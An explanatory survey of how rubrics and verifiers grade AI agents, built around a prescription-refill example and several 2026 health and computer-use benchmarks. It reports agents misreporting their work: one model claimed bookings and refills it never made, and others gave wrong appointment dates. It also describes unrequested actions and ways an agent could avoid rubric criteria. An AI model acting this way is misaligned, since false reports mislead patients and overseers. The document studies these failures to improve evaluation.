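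*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for web-browsing agents that scores process and outcome separately. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned. The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The agent loses process points only for mistakes within its control, such as choosing the wrong product, giving up after one attempt or claiming success without evidence. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page it has no password for therefore gets full process credit but fails on outcome.

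The two scores can differ a lot. On 597 web tasks, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 63.5% on process and 39.9% on outcome. Rosset and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to websites that block the agent. The process score also allows partial credit, which probably explains some of the gap.

Agents also do things nobody asked for, such as adding a warranty to a purchase. A rubric cannot list every unwanted action in advance, so this grader checks the run a second time for them. For the refill, comparing her record before and after is simpler. If the agent also changed her insurance details, the comparison would show it even if nobody had predicted that mistake.

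### What the grader needs to see

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of agents that operate computers, distinguishes several kinds of evidence that an agent exported a document. The log can show that the agent gave the export command. A file check shows that a file exists, but the grader has to open it to see whether its contents are right. Similarly, a logged refill request is weaker evidence than a changed medication record.

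The NorthCUA grader can open programs and files in the agent's workspace after the agent stops, and could change what it is inspecting. The system therefore saves evidence of the final state before the grader begins and records the grader's actions separately.

Deciding in advance which evidence to give a grader is hard. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) analyzes 2,464 criteria for financial work and finds that two criteria testing the same skill can require different files. Converting a file to plain text can also remove the information needed to judge a criterion. For example, in a text copy of a spreadsheet, a total that someone typed in may look the same as one that a formula calculated.

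*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) collects three independent records of every run: the agent's actions, the logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of its files and environment at the end. The service logs are particularly useful because the agent doesn't write them. The benchmark hides its checks from the agent until the run is over, so the agent can't tailor its work to them. It has 300 tasks and 2,159 rubric items, about seven per task. Code checks file contents, tool parameters and forbidden actions, while a model judges open-ended qualities such as the reasoning in an answer.

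A plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that this combined method found, and 13% of the failures to recover from errors. Because the combined method is the reference, these figures don't show how many violations both methods missed. Code can also consistently check the wrong thing, so people need to ask whether each item fits the task, whether the items together cover it, and whether the saved evidence is enough to decide them. Ye and colleagues ran human studies to test whether the rubrics were adequate and how well the model judge agreed with people.

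Their score for a run is

$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times (\alpha \, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta \, s_{\text{robustness}})$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1. Robustness is the share of failing tool types that the agent later got to work, or 1 if none failed. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the refill agent scores 0.9 on completion. The record system and the pharmacy service both time out, and it recovers from only one of these failures, so its robustness is 0.5. Its score is 0.72 + 0.10, or 0.82. If it also ordered a painkiller that the task forbids, $s_{\text{safety}}$ would be 0 and so would the whole score.

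This is a gate with a cap of zero. Code applies it by matching the logs against 125 forbidden actions, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgment of what happened. But the code catches only actions that someone thought to forbid, and 214 of the 300 tasks have no forbidden actions listed.

Claw-Eval also runs each task three times to measure consistency. When it deliberately made tools fail, the share of tasks that agents passed at least once stayed fairly stable, but the share they passed all three times fell by as much as 24 percentage points. A clinic would care more about the second figure, since each patient's refill gets only one attempt.

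Some criteria require evidence that the grader has to produce. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) grades software that coding agents write in response to real users' requests. Experts confirmed 11 dimensions of quality, seven of which can be judged from the source code. The other four, which include whether the program works and whether its interface is usable, require running it or looking at its screens. Separate agents collect this evidence, and a judge model then scores each dimension 0, 1 or 2. The procedure runs three times for each piece of software.

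Although the judge had the same rubric as people, its first scores did not match theirs closely enough. Shi and colleagues added more exact evidence requirements over several rounds, until the judge reached human-level agreement on some dimensions. Agents given rubric-based feedback then improved their software by 10 percentage points on average. Both versions were graded with the same rubric, so some of that gain may come from meeting the rubric's criteria rather than the user's needs.

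Some checks need both code and a model. Code can confirm that the agent looked up the patient's allergies before ordering a drug, but not that it understood what it found. If the record lists an allergy to that drug and the agent ordered it anyway, the lookup was useless. A rubric is therefore better with separate criteria for looking up the allergies and acting on the result.

### PatientAgentBench

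*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests much like the refill. It comes from Amazon's health AI group and has 1,200 invented patients, two-thirds of them with several conditions or medicines. A language model plays each patient with one of six personalities, such as anxious, terse or skeptical. The agent sees the patient's record but not the story behind the request, so it has to ask. Clinicians rated the patient profiles 4.91 out of 5 for realism and the conversations 4.78, though some patients used unlikely phrases such as "crisis level symptoms."

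The agent has 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, remote care and patient details, and its actions have lasting effects. For example, a refill reduces the number remaining. The refill tool rejects a request unless the drug is in the record with a suitable status, refills remain and the patient has a preferred pharmacy. If a request is rejected because no pharmacy is on file, a good agent asks for one, adds it and tries again.

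The rubric has 102 criteria, grouped into 30 sub-dimensions under six dimensions. All conversations share these criteria, so a new patient doesn't require a new rubric. The table also gives the lowest and highest pass rates among ten models, and how often the model graders' score was within one point of the clinicians' average.

| Dimension | Sub-dimensions | Criteria | Weight | Pass rates | Within one point |
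|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | 5 | 18 | 2.0 | 56–99% | 79% |
| Workflow accuracy | 4 | 21 | 1.6 | 58–98% | 84% |
| Triage quality | 3 | 14 | 1.4 | 32–88% | 84% |
| Clinical helpfulness | 8 | 27 | 1.4 | 89–100% | 80% |
| Task completion | 3 | 10 | 1.0 | 93–100% | 88% |
| Conversational quality | 7 | 12 | 0.9 | 69–100% | 93% |

Task completion mostly measures the outcome, while workflow accuracy and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and from whom) mostly measure the process. False reports to the patient can lower several scores, including safety.

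Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, grade every conversation. They see the tool calls, the results and the patient's full story. Each model scores every dimension from 1 to 5 with a short explanation, and an average of 3 or more is a pass. Dimensions that a conversation hardly tests get a default score. The 102 criteria guide these scores, but the graders don't return a verdict on each one, so the rubric is analytic rather than atomic. A developer who sees a low workflow score has to read the explanations to find out which of the 21 workflow criteria the agent failed.

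Some faults force a score of 1 on a dimension. An agent that sends a refill request without the patient's confirmation gets 1 for workflow accuracy. One that claims to have taken a clinical action without a supporting tool call gets 1 for safety. But these rules don't limit the overall score. A conversation with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would average (2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5)/8.3, or 4.04, which is close to the best model's average. Vatanparvar and colleagues therefore advise looking at each dimension separately.

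Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall average, 4.25, followed by GPT-5.5 with 4.22. Qwen3-Next-80B, a model with downloadable weights, came last with 3.10. The top two models were also the graders, which is a concern because models can favor their own style. The researchers chose graders from two companies to reduce this bias and published each grader's scores separately.

The largest differences were in triage. Even the weakest models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient with several conditions asked for something routine, because they often carried out the request without asking about symptoms. For example, a patient whose tablets are making her faint may ask only for a refill.

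Qwen3-Next-80B often claimed to have booked appointments or requested refills when it had called no tool. It still passed 93% of conversations on task completion, compared with 58% on workflow accuracy. The 93% is hard to reconcile with the false claims, because a refill the model never requested isn't a completed task. The graders may have been too generous, since task completion was the only dimension on which they gave higher scores than clinicians did. Stronger models rarely invented actions but did misreport real ones. For example, some Claude models told a patient that an appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked it for July 3.

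To check the graders, eight licensed clinicians scored 75 conversations without seeing the graders' scores. They had first practiced on other conversations in three rounds. Three clinicians scored safety, triage and helpfulness, and the other five scored the rest. Pairs of clinicians were within one point of each other 63% to 93% of the time, depending on the dimension, and the graders were that close to clinicians about as often or more often. On triage, for example, the graders were within one point of clinicians in 84% of cases, compared with 70% for pairs of clinicians.

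Agreement within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale. A grader that always answered 3 would count as agreeing whenever the clinicians gave between 2 and 4. The graders also scored safety 0.95 points lower than clinicians on average. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this strictness desirable in health care, and it is better than missing dangers. But with a pass mark of 3, a shift of almost a point can turn many of the clinicians' passes into failures, so the safety pass rates are probably too low.

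The researchers also used the results to redesign the agent so that it asked complex patients about symptoms before acting, even on routine requests. Triage scores rose by 0.66 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.52 with Claude Sonnet 5, while task completion fell by less than 0.1. Because they designed the changes around this rubric's findings, a different rubric might show smaller gains.

### Rubrics for a single task or type of task

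Under PatientAgentBench's shared criteria, graders have to work out what each patient needs. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate rubric for each of 120 PowerPoint tasks. Each rubric is a tree that divides the whole task into parts and ends in individual checks, each of which returns a score from 0 to 1. Code performs most of each check and can call a model for judgments such as whether two titles mean the same thing.

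Critical checks test what the user asked for, and the others test matters such as formatting and unwanted changes. At a branch with both kinds, the score is

$$s = \max\{0,\; \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1 - \bar{s}_{\text{non}})\}$$

where the two terms are the average critical and non-critical scores. Suppose the refill agent orders the right drug from the wrong pharmacy, meeting one of two critical checks. It changes nothing else in the record but forgets the collection instructions, meeting one of two non-critical checks. It scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.35. Under the rule of an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, a zero on any critical check would make the score 0.

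Gandhi and colleagues chose the gentler rule because agents often finish only part of a slide-editing task, and a half-finished slide can still save the user time. But a prescription refill for the wrong drug should probably get no credit at all, whereas a phone call can fix one sent to the wrong pharmacy.

Models drafted the PowerPoint rubrics, and six people then corrected them, reviewed one another's rubrics and tried them on work at various stages of completion. This took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes per task. In a test on 30 tasks, the rubrics' scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 with human judgments. Kendall's tau compares how two methods order pairs of items, and without ties, 0.77 would mean they agreed on about 88% of pairs. The test was fairly easy because the annotators had deliberately made attempts ranging from no progress to perfect.

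In *AdaRubric*, Ding (2026) tried to avoid most of this work by having a model generate about five dimensions for each type of task and reusing them for every run of that type. For tasks that chain together several software services, these might include choosing the right service and recovering from errors. A model scores each step of a run from 1 to 5 on every dimension, and the method averages the scores across steps, giving later steps more weight. On web tasks, the scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human rankings, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o grading without a rubric.

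In Ding's example, a run that scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning still averages 3.8, so the method sets a minimum score for each dimension. For safety-critical work, the method can also use the lowest step score instead of the average, so seven careful steps don't offset sending the wrong prescription in the eighth.

Five experts rated the generated dimensions on 60 tasks and compared them with other rubrics, using a scale from 1 to 5.

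| Rubric | Relevance | Separateness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (helpfulness, safety, fluency) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Manual template for the field | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| AdaRubric | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Expert-designed | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The generic dimensions are reasonably distinct from one another but leave out most of what matters in an agent's task. The generated dimensions come close to the experts' and fall furthest behind on completeness. They sometimes missed specialized problems, such as websites that test whether a visitor is human or limit how often a program can call them. The gap may be larger than it appears, because reviewers find it hard to notice missing criteria. A pharmacist editing the generated draft for refills might add a criterion for what to do when the patient has run out early.

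### Do process criteria punish unusual but valid routes?

One objection to grading the process is that it rewards agents for working the way the rubric's author would. An agent that finds a quicker method may lose points for skipping unnecessary steps. Gandhi and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only the original presentation with the finished one, so an agent can click through menus or edit the file with code.

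That works for slides because nearly everything the user cares about is in the file. It doesn't work for refills. If one agent checks the patient's allergies and another doesn't, and she has none, both leave the same record. The second agent was lucky, and across thousands of patients it would eventually refill a drug that a patient is allergic to. Clinics require the allergy check, so skipping it is not a valid shortcut. *NorthCUA Technical Report* takes a similar position, counting explicitly required procedures towards task completion and recording detours and repetition separately.

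The objection does apply to criteria that prescribe a route for no good reason. A criterion such as "Opens the medication list before the patient's profile" would penalize an agent for a harmless difference in order. PatientAgentBench avoids some of these mistakes. Its graders should not count several searches with different settings as inefficient, and an agent that sends a patient with chest pain straight to emergency care is not penalized for asking no questions.

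Other parts of its rubric are more rigid. To score 4 for triage outside an emergency, an agent must normally ask at least two or three targeted questions, unless the record already contains the answers. An agent that learns everything it needs from one excellent question could therefore score lower than one that asks three ordinary ones. "Finds out whether she has had side effects" would be a better criterion than a minimum number of questions, because it specifies what the agent needs to learn but not how.

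Strict graders reject some good runs even when they judge only the outcome. On two sets of web tasks, the grader built by Rosset and colleagues accepted 1% and 8% of the runs that people considered failures, but it rejected 32% and 31% of those they considered successes. Some of the rejected runs may have taken unusual routes, while others were failures that people had mistaken for successes. When annotators for one of the sets saw the grader's reasons, they changed about 17% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure.

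Rubric writers can check for this problem by having an expert read the runs that meet every outcome criterion but fail a process criterion. If the expert objects to the missing step even though nothing went wrong, the criterion should stay. If not, the writers should revise it to describe what the step was meant to achieve.

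## How does a rubric decide which criteria apply?

A clinic that grades its agent with one shared rubric needs criteria for chest pain, pregnancy, dosing questions, failed tools and patients who have run out of refills. Most requests involve one or two of these, and many involve none. A criterion about recovering from a pharmacy outage does not apply to a run where the pharmacy's system worked. PatientAgentBench handles this coarsely, by giving a default score to any dimension that a conversation hardly tests.

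Task-specific rubrics mostly don't have to decide which criteria apply. HealthBench's physicians read each conversation before writing its criteria, about 11 on average, so they left out whatever didn't apply. A shared rubric needs another way to exclude irrelevant criteria. For example, one of the 29 criteria in Health-SCORE, the shared rubric condensed from HealthBench, is that the answer "should provide a combination therapy." This is appropriate for tuberculosis but not for a patient who needs a single drug.

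Criteria like these are conditional. Each counts only when a stated fact, called its trigger, is true. The criteria that apply to a given task or run make up its active set.

### Three kinds of trigger

| Kind of trigger | Example | Requirement | When the grader can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact in the task | The patient reports chest pain | Tells her to get emergency care now | Before the run |
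| An event in the trajectory | The pharmacy's system returned an error | Tries the request again | During or after the run |
| The result of another criterion | The reply states a dose | The dose is within the safe range | After judging the other criterion |

Some criteria depend on facts in the task. These facts are the same for every agent, so a team can decide once which of these criteria apply and use them to grade every agent. Other criteria depend on events during a run, which can differ between agents. If the pharmacy's system times out for one agent but works for another, different criteria apply to the two runs even though the patient made the same request. A criterion can also depend on another criterion, so that the grader doesn't have to judge, for example, whether a dose is safe when the reply gives no dose.

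Agents can influence some triggers and so avoid the criteria attached to them. Suppose a simulated patient has fainted twice but mentions it only if asked. If the trigger is "The patient says she has fainted," an agent that asks no questions is never graded on the criterion about fainting. Changing the trigger to "The patient has fainted" and checking it against the story behind the simulation prevents this. Real conversations have no such story, so a rubric for them needs an unconditional criterion for asking about symptoms. The dose criterion also needs a companion that requires a dose whenever the patient needs one. Otherwise an agent can avoid the safety check by not giving a specific dose.

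### Asking two questions instead of one

Rubric writers often put the trigger and the requirement in one sentence, such as "If the pharmacy's system returns an error, the agent tells the patient." In a run with no error, one grader may answer "met," because the agent broke no rule, and another "not met," because the agent told the patient nothing. Both answers are defensible, and the disagreement doesn't reflect the quality of the agent's work. A Health-SCORE criterion has the same structure, requiring a different drug and dose "if the patient has abnormal organ function."

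Splitting the sentence removes the ambiguity:

1. Trigger: Did the agent's last attempt to send the refill request return an error?
2. Requirement, only if the answer is yes: Does the final message tell the patient that the request did not go through?

Writing the trigger as its own question also makes the author think about when the criterion should apply. The original sentence would have required an apology even if the agent had already fixed the error on a second attempt, a case that the words "last attempt" exclude.

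*Skill Coverage* (2026) uses this two-step procedure to measure how many of the constraints in an agent's written instructions a set of test runs exercises. It splits each constraint into an applicability condition and an expected behavior. The grader checks whether the condition arose in the run. If it did, the grader marks the behavior as a pass or a fail; otherwise, the constraint is "not covered" and gets no verdict. Two people independently labeled a sample to see whether they could apply the procedure consistently. The researchers then compared a model's labels with human ones before using the model at scale.

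A judge can also decide whether a criterion applies and whether the agent met it in a single call, which takes less compute. The judge prompt in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) offers three verdicts on an agent's trajectory: satisfied, violated, or not applicable because the situation never arose. For a violation, the judge must also give the step number and quote the offending action word for word. For "not applicable," it only has to give a one-sentence reason, so if it overlooks an error message and wrongly chooses that verdict, a reviewer has little to check.

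Asking graders separately whether a criterion's trigger is present and whether its requirement is met also gives a separate agreement figure for each question. If graders agree on 99% of triggers but only 80% of requirements, the rubric's writers know to rewrite the requirement.

### Google's adaptive yes-or-no questions

Selecting criteria can save human graders' time as well as computation. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a method that Google researchers developed for questions about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The researchers began with a conventional rubric that used rating scales and open-ended answers, then broke it over several rounds into narrow yes-or-no questions, which they call a Precise Boolean rubric.

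The new rubric was much longer. A model could work through it, but people took too long, so the researchers added a filter to create the Adaptive Precise Boolean rubric. For each rubric question, Google's Gemini model receives the user's query, the response under evaluation and the question itself, then classifies the question as relevant or irrelevant. Graders answer only the relevant questions.

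To check Gemini's filter, three medical experts also labeled the questions as relevant or not, and the majority decided. The researchers could then compare the expert-filtered rubric with the Gemini-filtered one.

The yes-or-no questions produced significantly higher agreement between graders than the rating scales, measured by intraclass correlation. The adaptive version kept that agreement and cut evaluation time by more than half, making it faster than the rating scales too. Gemini's filter matched the experts' selection with an accuracy of only 0.77 and an F1 of 0.83, but graders agreed as closely with its selection as with the experts'. Metwally and McDuff conclude that an imperfect filter is good enough.

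That conclusion holds for agreement, but graders can agree even if the filter picked the wrong questions. If it wrongly drops a question about kidney function, every grader skips that question and they still agree. The average scores are better evidence. As the researchers gave the model more of the user's health data, the scores rose in much the same way with either filter, so the broad trend was visible without the missing questions, though a rare and serious fault could still go undetected.

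Showing the response to the filter lets it detect triggers that depend on the response, such as whether it states a dose. But if a response never mentions kidneys, the filter may treat the kidney question as irrelevant, even though the question is meant to catch that omission. Two responses to the same query can also get different questions.

In another test, a model answered health questions using data from 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol, once with each person's full data and once without the most relevant test results. An automated grader using the yes-or-no questions consistently scored the second set of answers lower. With rating scales, the difference was smaller, and sometimes the second set scored higher.

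### RubricsTree

Checking every criterion separately becomes slow when a rubric has a hundred of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) organize theirs as a tree, so that one decision can rule out a whole branch of criteria. Their system, RubricsTree, has more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for grading personal health agents, which answer questions using data from wearable devices and lab tests. Eight health researchers and engineers and a lead physician developed the criteria while reviewing about 4,000 real user queries, adding new ones when the existing ones could not check something a query called for.

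The top of the tree holds broad capabilities, such as medical skill and use of the person's own health data. These divide into narrower aspects, and the yes-or-no criteria are the leaves. A language model acts as the router. It starts at the top and looks below a branch only if it judges that branch relevant to the query and the user's context. Each leaf $l_i$ gets a relevance score $g$ between 0 and 1, which combines the relevance of every step on the path to it. The leaf joins the active set if the score reaches a threshold:

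$$L_{\text{active}} = \{\, l_i : g(q, c, l_i) \ge \tau(q, c) \,\}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $c$ is the context and $\tau$ is the threshold, which the router sets for each query. Suppose the router gives medication a relevance of 0.9, side effects 0.8 and the leaf "Asks whether the dizziness began with the new tablet" 0.7. If it multiplies these values, the leaf scores about 0.50, so it would be active at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.6. The router should choose a low threshold for emergencies, where missing a criterion is worse than including an unnecessary one.

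The researchers seem to have used a simpler procedure in some experiments. Their published selection prompt gives the model the whole list of criteria at once, each with its position in the tree and its trigger condition. The model selects criteria for relevance, without scores or a threshold.

### How the tree sets the weights

Each branch divides its weight equally among its children. A leaf's weight is therefore the product of these divisions along its path:

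$$W(L) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C(x_{i-1})|}$$

where $|C(x_{i-1})|$ is the number of children at each step and $K$ is the leaf's depth. Suppose a tree has two sub-aspects, one with 2 leaves and one with 10. Each sub-aspect gets half the weight. The leaves in the small one weigh 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, and those in the large one weigh 1/2 × 1/10, or 1/20.

The score on a dimension is the weighted share of active criteria that the response meets:

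$$S_d = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i \, f_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and both sums cover only the active leaves.

These weights keep a topic with many criteria from dominating the score, but they don't reflect how much each criterion matters. If the sub-aspect with 10 leaves covers emergencies and the other covers use of the person's data, failing to mention an ambulance lowers the score a fifth as much as overlooking one sleep measurement.

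Routing also changes the balance between topics. Suppose the router activates both data leaves and 4 of the 10 emergency leaves. The active weights add up to 1/2 + 4/20, or 0.7, and the emergency criteria supply 0.2 of that. Their share of the score drops from 50% to 29% because the router left out six irrelevant criteria. Recalculating the weights after routing, with half for each sub-aspect that has any active leaves, would prevent this.

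### How well RubricsTree agrees with experts

Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an existing Google method that scores responses against general principles, using judgments from five health experts and a physician as the reference. RubricsTree agreed more closely with those judgments than the Google method did, with an intraclass correlation of 0.876 versus 0.291 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.787 versus 0.431.

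| Type of query | RubricsTree kappa | Baseline kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| Action plan | 0.806 | 0.364 |
| Symptoms | 0.724 | 0.540 |
| Medical explanation | 0.657 | 0.304 |

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how much the routing contributed, because RubricsTree also replaced general principles with narrow yes-or-no criteria. Metwally and McDuff found that such criteria alone improve agreement. The six evaluators were only "mostly" separate from the panel that built the tree, and just one was a physician.

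The researchers also tested whether the method scored a response lower when it got worse. They had the agent answer with good instructions and complete data, then spoiled the inputs in four ways and had it answer again. The table shows how often each method gave the second response a lower score, as a range across the four query types.

| What the researchers changed | RubricsTree | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
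| Removed important instructions | 63–76% | 40–69% |
| Removed user data | 67–89% | 23–36% |
| Added unsafe instructions | 94–97% | 56–71% |
| Replaced user data with false values | 97–100% | 49–58% |

The baseline gave the spoiled responses a higher average score than the originals in 9 of the 16 combinations, while RubricsTree never did. But RubricsTree was much better at detecting false or unsafe content than missing instructions. Random scoring would detect close to half of the changes, so 63% is a weak result. Some of the removed instructions may have made little difference to the response.

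### What the router misses

Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of selecting criteria with experts' selections.

| Method | Accuracy | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Compare numerical representations of the query's and each criterion's meaning | 61.3% | 3.2 seconds |
| Ask a model about every criterion separately | 76.1% | 64.2 seconds |
| Route down the tree | 80.6% | 5.6 seconds |

Comparing meanings numerically is fast but sensitive to wording, so it can miss a criterion about dyspnea when the user writes the synonym "shortness of breath." Asking about every criterion separately took more than ten times as long as the tree and was slightly less accurate, perhaps because the model judges each leaf without first considering the broader topic.

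Accuracy overstates how well all three methods perform, because most criteria are irrelevant to any one query. The published figures imply that experts selected about a third of the criteria, so a router that activated nothing would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Recall, the share of relevant criteria that the router found, is more useful. When experts made their selections from scratch, the tree router's recall was 69% overall and 58% on medical explanations. On symptoms, half of the criteria it selected were ones the experts had left out.

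When experts instead reviewed and corrected the router's selection, its recall rose to 90%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the router can scale up expert review without losing rigor. But the experts may have overlooked criteria missing from the router's list, as Aich and colleagues' simulated experts did. The comparison in which experts chose criteria from scratch is the fairer test. Both sets of percentages are rough estimates, since they are consistent with a sample of only five queries with 98 criteria each.

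Trees have a particular weakness, which is that a relevant leaf survives only if the router makes the right decision at every level above it. If the router keeps 95% of the relevant branches at each of three levels, and its errors are independent, it finds

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

or 86% of the relevant criteria. To find 95% overall, it would need about 98% at each level. A recall of 69% is what three levels would give at about 89% each.

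The errors also come in clusters. If the router classifies a question about tiredness as unrelated to medication, it drops every medication criterion at once, including the one about drugs that cause drowsiness. Someone reading the results can't see that these criteria are missing, though they could see an unnecessary criterion, which wastes a grader call and may unfairly lower the score.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss rare criteria that are critical for safety, and they rely partly on low thresholds to prevent this. A simpler safeguard is to keep those criteria out of the tree and check their triggers in every run, since asking ten extra questions per run would be a much smaller problem than missing an emergency.

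### Health-SCORE's relevance scores

Health-SCORE has only 29 criteria, so it can select among them without a tree. A model rates each criterion's relevance to the conversation from 1 to 5, and the method keeps those rated above a fixed threshold. For example, a criterion about the layout of a clinical note should get a high rating when a doctor asks for a note and a low one when a patient asks about a rash. The method keeps an average of 11.5 criteria per conversation, close to the average of 10.5 that physicians wrote for the same conversations.

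Yang and colleagues compared these selections with the general criteria that matched each physician's rubric, and the two agreed 83% of the time. Agreement varied by only about a percentage point across four selector models and a range of prompts and settings, which suggests that changing the model won't fix the remaining errors. If the 83% refers to single decisions, about 5 of the 29 decisions in each conversation are wrong.

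Health-SCORE provides the clearest evidence that irrelevant criteria do harm. The researchers gave models either all 29 criteria or only the selected ones as guidance, then scored their answers on the physicians' own criteria. These are the results on HealthBench's health data tasks, for which the researchers also trained the two Qwen models with the criteria.

| Model | All 29 criteria | Selected criteria |
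|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.051 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.279 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.328 | 0.445 |
| o3 | 0.391 | 0.509 |
| GPT-5 | 0.486 | 0.597 |

Selection helped every model, especially the smallest. The gains were smaller on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5's score rose from 0.397 to 0.429. However, the experiment tests criteria as instructions to the model that writes the answer. A model told to provide a combination therapy may add a drug the patient doesn't need. A grader given the same criterion would only mark it as not met, so the harm to an evaluation could be smaller.

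### GEAR's links between criteria

None of these selectors accounts for one criterion depending on another. If the grader is lenient, simply adding up the points can credit a reply for a safe dose when it states no dose. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose GEAR, which records such dependencies and adjusts the score. They designed it for rubrics used as rewards in training.

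Before training starts, a small language model reads the query and its rubric and draws links from one criterion to another. There are three types of link, each with a number $\lambda$ for how much of the dependent criterion's value survives if the criterion it depends on fails:

- A weak prerequisite keeps 0.6. Suggesting warm compresses makes more sense after identifying a muscle strain, but is worth something without it.
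- A strong prerequisite keeps 0.2. Concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause depends on having said that the potassium result is normal.
- An activation link keeps nothing, because the dependent criterion doesn't apply at all.

The grader gives each criterion $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being met. GEAR then adjusts it for every criterion $j$ on which it depends:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left( \hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \right)$$

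Suppose a reply says "take your usual tablet once a day." The grader assigns a 45% probability that this states a dose and an 80% probability that the dose is safe. With an activation link, the safety criterion gets 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.36. A hard gate turns every judgment into yes or no, so it would treat the reply as stating no dose and give the safety criterion 0.

The table shows how models performed after training with each method, averaged over HealthBench and benchmarks for writing and law.

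| How the reward treats dependencies | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Writes each condition into the criterion's text | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than ignoring the dependencies. With a hard gate, when a grader wrongly fails one criterion, every criterion that depends on it fails too. Writing the conditions into the criteria text achieved slightly more than half of GEAR's gain without a new formula, so it is a good first step for any team. The links also have to be correct, since random links gave slightly worse results than no links on HealthBench.

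Two people checked 180 of the links and judged 91.7% of them valid. They did not look for links the model had missed. GEAR also can't represent alternatives, such as when an agent may either request a new prescription or message the doctor.

It is easy to choose the wrong trigger for a criterion. In one example from GEAR's instructions, the criterion "Mentions the patient is pregnant" activates a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. GEAR's formula treats both criteria as judgments of the response. A response that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy would therefore escape the penalty, although it deserves it most. The trigger should be the pregnancy itself, which is a fact in the task.

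### Triggers that code can detect

Events in a trajectory often leave clear traces, such as an error message or a changed record, that code can find without a model. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to reward agents for individual steps during training. The agents do household tasks in a text-based simulation, buy products in a simulated online shop and answer questions with a search engine.

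For each of these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 15 yes-or-no rules once, before training. Five detect useful new information, five invalid actions and five progress on the task. Code then fills in the details of each task and does all the judging during training, without a model. For example, if the agent has to buy a navy shirt in extra large for under $50, the code inserts the color, size and price limit, then compares the shop's page with the rules after each step. Selecting navy triggers a progress rule, while a rejection message from the shop triggers a rule for invalid actions.

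With Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher in the shop than competing training methods. This is evidence that the rules reward useful steps, but it doesn't show that they would grade a finished run as an expert would.

TRCA's rules stay inactive when evidence is missing or ambiguous. This makes sense in training, because an agent shouldn't gain or lose points for something the code can't confirm. In an evaluation, it would hide a problem. If the pharmacy's log fails to record a timeout, the criterion about recovering from errors is dropped without notice. An evaluator should record "the trigger did not occur" and "the log doesn't show whether it occurred" as different results.

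*TRCA* also penalizes the invalid action itself. A pharmacy outage isn't a refill agent's fault, so the resulting error should activate only a criterion about what the agent did next.

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to this. A model examines outputs from past runs and drafts rules for detecting problems. Code uses the rules to label each step of a new run as an error, a warning or "ok." A single model judge then receives the labels and grades the whole run. Any output that matches no rule counts as "ok," so if the pharmacy changes the wording of its error message, the code may treat a failed request as a success until someone updates the rules.

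### Should a model, code or an expert choose?

| Who selects | Works best for | Typical error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, before the run | Facts in a fixed set of tasks | Can't foresee events during the run | Expert time for every new task |
| Code | Errors, tool calls and changes to records | Misses anything in an unfamiliar format | Writing and updating the rules |
| Model | Facts and events that people describe in their own words | Drops relevant criteria without a trace | Model calls for every run |

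For a fixed benchmark, experts should label the facts in each task, because the labels can be reused whenever someone tests a new agent. Asking them whether each criterion applies to each task would be slow, since 500 tasks and 100 criteria would require 50,000 decisions. They could instead label 20 facts per task, such as whether the patient is pregnant or has no refills left, and code could look up which criteria each fact triggers. That takes 10,000 decisions, and a new criterion that depends on an existing fact needs no further labeling.

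A clinic that grades live requests can't prepare in this way, because nobody knows in advance what patients will ask. Code can still check the medication record for allergies and the logs for errors, but a model has to recognize that "my heart feels squeezed" means chest pain. When one criterion depends on another, the grader can decide during grading whether it applies. For example, it can skip the question about whether the dose is safe if it has found that the reply gives no dose.

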